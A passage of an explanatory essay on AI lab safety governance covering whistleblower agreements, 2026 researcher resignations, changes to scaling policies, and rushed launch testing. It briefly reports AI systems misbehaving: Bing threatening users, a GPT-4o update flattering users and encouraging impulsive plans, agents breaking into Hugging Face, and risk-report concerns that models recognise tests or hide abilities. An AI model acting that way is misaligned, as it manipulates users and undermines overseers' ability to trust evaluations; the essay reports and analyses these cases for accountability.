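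Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a protest. Sundar Pichai apologised for the distrust the episode had caused but did not say the company had been wrong. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her emails for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential files out of the company. That spring it announced plans to double its AI ethics researchers to 200, soon after showing them that it might stop them from publishing criticism of its products.

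Something similar may have happened at OpenAI with less publicity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left its governance team in 2024, told Fortune (2024) there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo had also refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that the company required departing employees to promise never to criticise it and never to acknowledge that they had made the promise. Kahn reports that employees who broke the promise could lose shares they had already earned, and that OpenAI told staff they would also lose those shares if they refused to sign. Kokotajlo thought he was giving up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

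Altman said he had not known about the provision, was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and had never used it to take anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel shares. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, whether or not they had signed. But OpenAI was a private company, so people could sell their shares only in sales it arranged. The pseudonymous essayist gwern noted that, as of July 2025, OpenAI still had the power to keep former staff from selling.

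The terms were probably effective even though OpenAI never enforced them, because a researcher with most of their savings in company shares would hesitate to test them. The effect was also hard for outsiders to see, because they could not tell whether a safety researcher who left and said nothing had no complaint or had signed the terms.

In July 2024 Anthropic admitted that it, like OpenAI, had used such promises in some of its severance agreements, and said it would not hold anyone to them. That October it committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such terms to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

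### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four of the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and that many of the dangers they worried about broke no law. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

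- Don't make staff promise not to criticise the company over risks, and don't take away their earned shares or pay if they do.
- Give current and former staff an anonymous way to report such concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Let staff raise the same concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

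OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and welcomed debate. The first request was easy to grant because the exit agreements had become an embarrassment. The fourth would let employees decide when a company's own procedures had failed, and an employee who judged wrongly could help a competitor or show criminals how to misuse a model. To limit these risks, staff would have to use other channels first and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. But an employee who sees a danger a few days before a launch may not have time to wait for an answer through those channels.

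### Three calls to leave in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He had spent three years in all at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood it well but were racing because they trusted nobody else to get there first. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

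Coxon had limited evidence about Anthropic itself. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been there for four months and had not seen the company compromise on safety, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to skip steps. He had given up money to say this by leaving two months before his first Anthropic shares were due, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

His warning carried more weight because senior people at Anthropic publicly backed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and that the company had no plan clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried. Neither man was leaving or had a new project to promote. Hubinger's figure is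 a personal estimate that isn't based on measurement, but the public learned from it what a person responsible for the problem believed.

On 13 September Dario Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that they agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei proposed only pacing. Anthropic's staff were evidently free to contradict the company's public tone, but this gave them no say over what it trained next. Speaking out in this way would have been hard at OpenAI under its old exit agreements.

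David Robinson, who left OpenAI weeks later, made a more detailed complaint. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October he wrote in The Atlantic that the company rushed from one launch to the next with too little time for care, and that frontier labs needed the rigour of nuclear power plants. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

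Robinson argued against iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. His example was that summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company can learn from small failures and repair the damage, but Robinson's point was that it can't count on the next one being small. OpenAI said it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices.

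On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), asking more of them to leave. He wrote that safety work inside the labs was not slowing the race enough and sometimes gave way to shipping the next model. He admitted that he had played down such warnings for years because he loved the work and did not want to believe that it could do harm. He rejected the "if not us" argument, whether companies or countries make it.

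Bengio also has an organisation to staff. He told readers that LawZero, the Montreal non-profit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design, needed people like them. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. His interest in hiring doesn't make his argument wrong, and LawZero gives people who leave somewhere to work. But a researcher deciding whether to follow his advice has to judge whether LawZero can affect what the frontier labs build.

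### The case for staying

Bengio conceded that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public. They can test a model before anyone else sees it and may be able to get a flaw fixed. The other common reason for staying is the belief that less conscientious people will replace those who stop. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many of the safety researchers he knows feel trapped between that prospect and the risk of taking part in enormous harm if they carry on.

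The strength of that reason depends on the job. Coxon helped make models more capable, so his departure slightly reduced the effort going into the race. When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses some of its ability to find problems and may build its models just as soon. Kahn's account of Superalignment after Sutskever stopped work suggests how much a team can lose when it loses one senior person. If everyone who took Bengio's advice worked on safety, the labs would be left with the staff least inclined to object.

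Employees have also changed a company's plans by threatening to leave together. Farrow and Marantz report that in OpenAI's early years its executives considered playing governments off against one another to raise money, but dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman has said that the proposal was not serious. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff used the same threat to get Altman back, so employees don't necessarily use this power to promote caution. In July 2026 more than 1,300 staff from several labs signed a petition asking for ways to slow AI development, which they could do only because they had stayed in their jobs.

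People who stay may gradually stop objecting. In an interview with Time that Bengio quotes, Coxon described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could, even if they thought there was a decent chance of losing control. Staff can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them leave, such as a launch that goes ahead despite a failed test. Otherwise, they can find a reason to stay after each new disappointment.

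Two weeks before he wrote, Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI systems. He argued that a company could lose control of its AI without the public knowing, and that outside checks would change the companies' incentives. An evaluator at METR can publish findings that a lab employee could not, though METR still relies on the labs for access to their unreleased models.

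### What the law protects

Since 2024 California and the European Union have given some AI employees legal protection, and US senators have proposed more.

| Rule | Status | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
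| EU whistleblower directive | Has covered the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, serious security flaws, and failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, the attorney general, Congress or managers |

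SB 53 partly addresses the complaint in the Right to Warn letter, because an employee can report a danger that breaks no law. But the danger must be a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates, and brief their directors every quarter. These briefings could make directors less dependent on executives than OpenAI's were in 2023.

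California's SB 53 would have done little for the people who spoke out in autumn 2026. Coxon worked on pretraining, so the law probably didn't cover him, and he wrote to the public instead of the attorney general. Robinson's job was probably close enough to risk assessment to be covered, but the law doesn't protect an essay in a magazine. Neither man seems to have needed its protection, since both had resigned and neither relied on secret documents. Employees who want to keep their jobs are more exposed. Bot Mutiny notes reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Whether the law protects people in that position depends on what the information was and who received it.

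It makes sense to send reports to officials first, because public disclosure can reveal how to misuse or steal a model. But the official must be able to understand the report and act before the launch. None of these rules lets the employee who reports a danger delay the launch in the meantime.

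## Writing down in advance when to stop

Someone who objects to a launch a week beforehand has to argue against a deadline and against colleagues who have worked on the model for months. A stopping rule moves that argument earlier, because the company decides before the model exists what test result would make it halt, and publishes the decision. Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a framework of this kind, in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 others had followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI. California, New York and the European Union now require such frameworks by law.

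### How a stopping rule works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the company's last edition built around a stopping rule. Its treatment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shows the five steps.

1. Name a dangerous capability. Here it is helping people to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
2. Set a threshold. A model crosses it if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic compares what attackers could do with the model and what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have money and up to a year.
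3. Test for it. Anthropic ran full tests when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one it had fully tested, a measure that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It also ran them after six months of smaller improvements. Testers used versions without safety training, because a thief could remove it.
4. State the safeguards required. This threshold called for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which meant defences that hold up against persistent attempts at misuse, and security that keeps criminals and most other attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic expected the security to occupy 5–10% of its employees.
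5. Say what halts if the safeguards are missing. If no temporary measure gave the same protection, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the weakness was in security. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

Under the policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it.

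Committing early appeals to a company because nobody has yet promised the model to customers or counted on its revenue. People who would disagree about a particular launch can still agree on a general rule. Staff also learn what they must build before they are allowed to launch.

The rule is fragile because the company writes it, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite it. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. They also proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The rule is also fragile because the company writes it when it knows least about the systems it will cover. In September 2023 language models mostly answered questions in a chat window, and within three years they were writing and running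 code on their own.

### The pause commitment, 2023 to 2025

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless development.

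Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This clause was in a footnote, and many people who relied on the promise seem not to have noticed it.

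The same edition replaced fixed tests with a general duty to argue that a model was safely below each threshold. Anthropic's online list of updates (2026) includes some small breaches from the first year. The company finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic disclosed these breaches itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. But it dealt with the late tests partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six.

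Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It no longer required Anthropic to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with regular access to the systems that hold them. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a general method of bypassing the filters was more likely to cause this than theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic adopted it just when it had to meet the standard.

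Even so, the rule worked in this case. Anthropic wasn't sure that Opus 4 had crossed the biological threshold, but it applied the safeguards anyway. The safeguards were ready in time, so the company didn't need to pause.

The threshold for AI research was harder to judge. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped the threshold.

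### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop theft by states. It has also dropped its general promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

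Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Version 3.0 defined this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
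- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 added that the company might also pause in situations the policy didn't cover. Such a pause can be open-ended. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said the November 2026 delay could go on longer "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January.

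The AI research threshold kept changing too. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. It is not met if AI tools speed up research but the overall pace of progress stays level for other reasons. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

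On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based this claim on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, that the model probably did not meet the threshold.

At a similar threshold, version 2.2 required at least enough security to stop state-backed thieves. Version 3.4 instead requires Anthropic to carry out its own plans, which include keeping and analysing detailed records of its AI development. Anthropic has to delay only if its rivals' position fits one of the two situations above.

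### A worked example

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that could compress two years of progress into one. The security needed to protect it from a hostile state will not be ready for three months, and a rival has just released an equally capable model.

Version 2.2 gives steps for missing safeguards only at ASL-3, but the same steps can be applied at this higher level. Anthropic first looks for a temporary measure that protects the weights equally well, such as an isolated network used for nothing else. If it finds one, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it and inform the board and the Trust. Otherwise, Anthropic deletes the weights. In either case, it stops training any model at least as capable until the full security is ready, a pause of about three months. To avoid the pause, Anthropic would have to use the footnote about careless rivals and lower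 its own requirements.

Under version 3.0, the rival's release means Anthropic has no lead, so the first situation doesn't apply. Whether Anthropic must delay depends on how well the rival and any other company with such a model have contained the risk.

| What Anthropic knows about rivals' safeguards | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence that they are all good | Pause training for three months | Delay until its own are as good |
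| The new model's are poor, and it puts the world at serious risk | May lower its requirements, if it admits the overall risk and lobbies for regulation | No duty to delay |
| Too little to tell | Pause training for three months | No duty to delay |

The last row is probably the most common case, because companies keep most security details secret. Both versions give Anthropic a way to continue if a rival is careless, but version 2.2 required it to stop unless it could justify an exception, while version 3.0 lets it continue unless it has strong evidence about its rivals.

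If Anthropic justifies going ahead under version 3.0 largely by pointing to the risks that other companies already pose, it must still publish a report comparing its models and safeguards with theirs. The board and the Trust must both approve the report.

The result is different for ordinary biological weapons, because Anthropic promises ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. But Williams and Freund point out that the new policy doesn't make clear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to keep that promise.

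### Was it ever a commitment?

In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic argued that if one company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that it had hoped crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

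The company also doubted that it could meet the higher standards alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which calls its top security level "currently not possible". But version 2.2 required only ASL-3 security at the next research threshold, and Anthropic already had that. Even the threshold after that set a minimum one level below RAND's top level, so RAND's finding doesn't show that the next step was out of reach. Williams and Freund describe another problem the change was meant to solve. When crossing a threshold imposes enormous burdens on a company, the company has a reason not to admit crossing it.

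Critics replied that a commitment the company drops under pressure was never a commitment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Evan Hubinger had once rebuked a sceptic by saying that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After the change, Hubinger maintained that he had meant only that the policy specified the conditions, and that he had not promised they would never change.

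Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to keep a rule it considered unworkable, and both thought it better to drop the promise openly than to break it quietly. But they complained that people had joined or supported Anthropic because of the promise, so the company should lose some trust for abandoning it. Mowshowitz concluded that only "statements of intent" remained.

The text of the old policy partly supports Anthropic, because the company had always reserved the right to revise it. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is hard. Anthropic says it introduced ASL-3 with reasonable difficulty, and it dropped the promise before reaching a level that might have been much harder to meet. The old policy did make the company build manageable safeguards, but nobody knows whether it would have made Anthropic fall behind its competitors.

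Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for standing up to the Pentagon the same week version 3.0 took effect. He said he had more hope for a stand a lab takes now than for a promise to take one later.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest, weaker policy to one that Anthropic would not follow. They still worried that other companies would weaken their promises without becoming more open in return.

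### Roadmaps, risk reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic offered greater openness in place of the pause commitment. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals, which the company calls ambitious but not binding, and the company judges for itself whether it has met them. One goal was to find ways past its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, who earn rewards for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an automated system achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports on a newer goal, a policy framework on how fast AI development should go.

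Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. The August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misaligned models on eight claims. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. The report also lists ways the case could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence. Their abilities may also change suddenly as they grow, and an argument that relies on what a model can't do becomes weaker as the model improves.

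The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the company has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request reviews, and it must approve the reviewers.

METR, which has expertise and access to confidential material, has reviewed parts of two of these reports. It isn't fully independent of the method, because Anthropic based its original policy on a framework METR had proposed. Even so, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in the February 2026 report that the risk from automated research was very low.

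Anthropic may have missed a threshold meant to warn it that its models were becoming more dangerous. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

Other researchers can check little of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and disclose these cuts.

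### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated each model's risk from low to critical in four areas, including cybersecurity. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

A new version in April 2025 kept two levels, High and Critical, and rated models on their capabilities before safeguards were added. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for the Critical level, and said it would halt further development of any model that reached that level until it had done so.

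The 2025 version also added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival. This is stricter than the footnote in Anthropic's version 2.2, which applied even to a rival that was only about to cross a threshold and didn't require Anthropic to remain the safer of the two. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

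Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets "critical capability levels" and uses early warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. By February 2025 the company described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Anthropic took a similar position a year later, but drew much more criticism because it had promised more.

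In 2026 OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, but still put it on sale as its flagship in mid-November. The 2025 rules allowed this only if OpenAI had already defined and put in place safeguards for the Critical level. The rating describes how dangerous a model could be without safeguards, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards work.

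## How much to test before a launch

A company can follow a stopping rule only if it tests its models well enough to know when the rule applies. Testing takes time, and a company that has already chosen a launch date may not have enough. Outsiders seldom learn which tests a company shortened or skipped. The best record comes from a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, because federal investigators obtained the car's data.

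### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was on a test drive, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk and had methamphetamine in her blood. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

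| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere at first, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, switching several times | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere at first, then along the next lane |
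| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere, so the car planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system normally predicted where an object would go next from its past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. As a result, it kept treating a woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

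The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but didn't brake. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had built in a one-second delay for the system to check the hazard or the operator to take over. The system didn't warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent a crash. Braking could no longer prevent this one, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

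The Volvo had its own emergency brake, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency brake prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

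The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her inattention as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's poor safety culture.

The wrong classifications were a technical fault, of a kind that developers should expect in an unfinished system. Uber's managers were responsible for how little protection there was when that fault occurred:

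- In autumn 2017 they cut the crew from two people to one. Uber said that a new tablet had made the second person's note-taking easier, and that the change let it run more cars. But the remaining operator had more to do, and no colleague to notice if she stopped watching the road.
- They had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the recordings. In under a year, the few checks they did make caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.
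- They had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in safety management.
- They trained operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, using motorised dummies, but put software on the road that made no allowance for such people.

Delaying braking and disabling Volvo's brake each dealt with a real engineering problem, but managers decided to test on public roads before anyone had found a better solution. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's brake could stay on, removed the delay and put a second person back in the car.

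Newspapers connected these choices to a deadline, though the NTSB did not. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) cites a New York Times report that Uber planned to open a self-driving taxi service in Arizona by December, and had moved to one operator despite some employees' safety concerns. Autofile (2018), drawing on the same newspaper, describes growing pressure to meet that goal and impress top executives. According to 12News, Uber's cars struggled to travel 13 miles before a person had to take over, while cars from its rival Waymo went about 5,600 miles in California. The difference in roads can hardly explain the whole gap.

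Fortune (2018) reports that days before the crash, Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, emailed senior managers that a car had been "damaged nearly every other day" in February. The NTSB's count is less alarming, with 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over 18 months, including 33 in which another vehicle hit the Uber car. Miller may have included more cases of minor damage, and he blamed operators as well as the technology.

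Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### ChatGPT, Bard and Bing

A chatbot's mistakes seemed much less dangerous than a car's, and in late 2022 OpenAI let the public help find them. The New York Times reported that the company was preparing GPT-4 when, in mid-November, managers told staff to release a chatbot based on an older model first. They did so partly because they worried that a rival would release one before them. ChatGPT came out 13 days later, on 30 November, as a free "research preview". OpenAI used what it learned from ChatGPT to improve GPT-4, which it spent about six months testing and refining before its release in March 2023.

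Google, which had held back its own language models, declared a "code red" that December. In January The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and speed up its reviews. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

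Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google employees who tried Bard before its release had called it "a pathological liar" and found that its advice on scuba diving could kill someone. One wrote that it was worse than useless and asked the company not to launch it. The New York Times reported that two reviewers had recommended against the release, and that Jen Gennai, who led the team that did these reviews, had changed their document to play down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document, and that a group of senior executives had approved a limited experiment. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, with a warning that it could be wrong.

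Microsoft had moved faster. According to The New York Times, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace had told colleagues in an email that worrying at that moment about things they could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error". He argued that the first company to introduce a product often wins in the long run. On 7 February, Microsoft released a preview of a Bing chatbot that ran on an early version of GPT-4.

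Within ten days Bing had threatened some of its users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft found that long conversations confused the model. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, and began relaxing the limits within a week.

Microsoft could have already known most of what this public release revealed. In November 2022, around the time of the tests in India that the Deployment Safety Board had not approved, someone complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Bing chatbot called Sidney was being rude. "Sydney" was Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot that misbehaved in February.

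### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first major chance to use its new Preparedness Framework. That July, The Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) reported that testers had squeezed the framework's checks into a single week. Three people said safety staff had felt pressed to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had also invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

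OpenAI answered that it "didn't cut corners", though it admitted that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. A member of the testing team said a week had been enough to finish the tests, but agreed that the schedule was "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and arranged with company leaders that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version that the team had already tested. His team also practised the tests in advance and booked human evaluators in several cities.

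The fallback was a good precaution because it meant a bad result would not have forced OpenAI to cancel the launch. Even the staff who complained had expected the model to pass, and nobody has shown that the tests missed a catastrophic danger. But a week leaves little time to investigate a surprise. In April 2025 the Financial Times quoted a tester of GPT-4 who said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper also reported that some testers of OpenAI's newer o3 model had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had sped up the work.

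### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o that flattered them, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The company had tested the update but discounted the one test that picked up the problem.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trained a GPT-4o update with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer an answer that agrees with them, and the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. In an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

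Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of users liked the new version in a trial, while some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impression alone. It released the update because the trial users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

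OpenAI staff saw by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. OpenAI said it would now treat problems in areas such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mainly covered harm a malicious user might do.

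A longer trial would not necessarily have helped, because it would still have measured what people liked. OpenAI needed a test for flattery, and not having one was harder to excuse because its staff had already been discussing the risk.

### What the lawsuits allege

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o. They alleged that the company had rushed the model out to beat Google. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

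Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the state's attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch forward to the day before Google's announcement and cut months of necessary testing to one week. It also alleges that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

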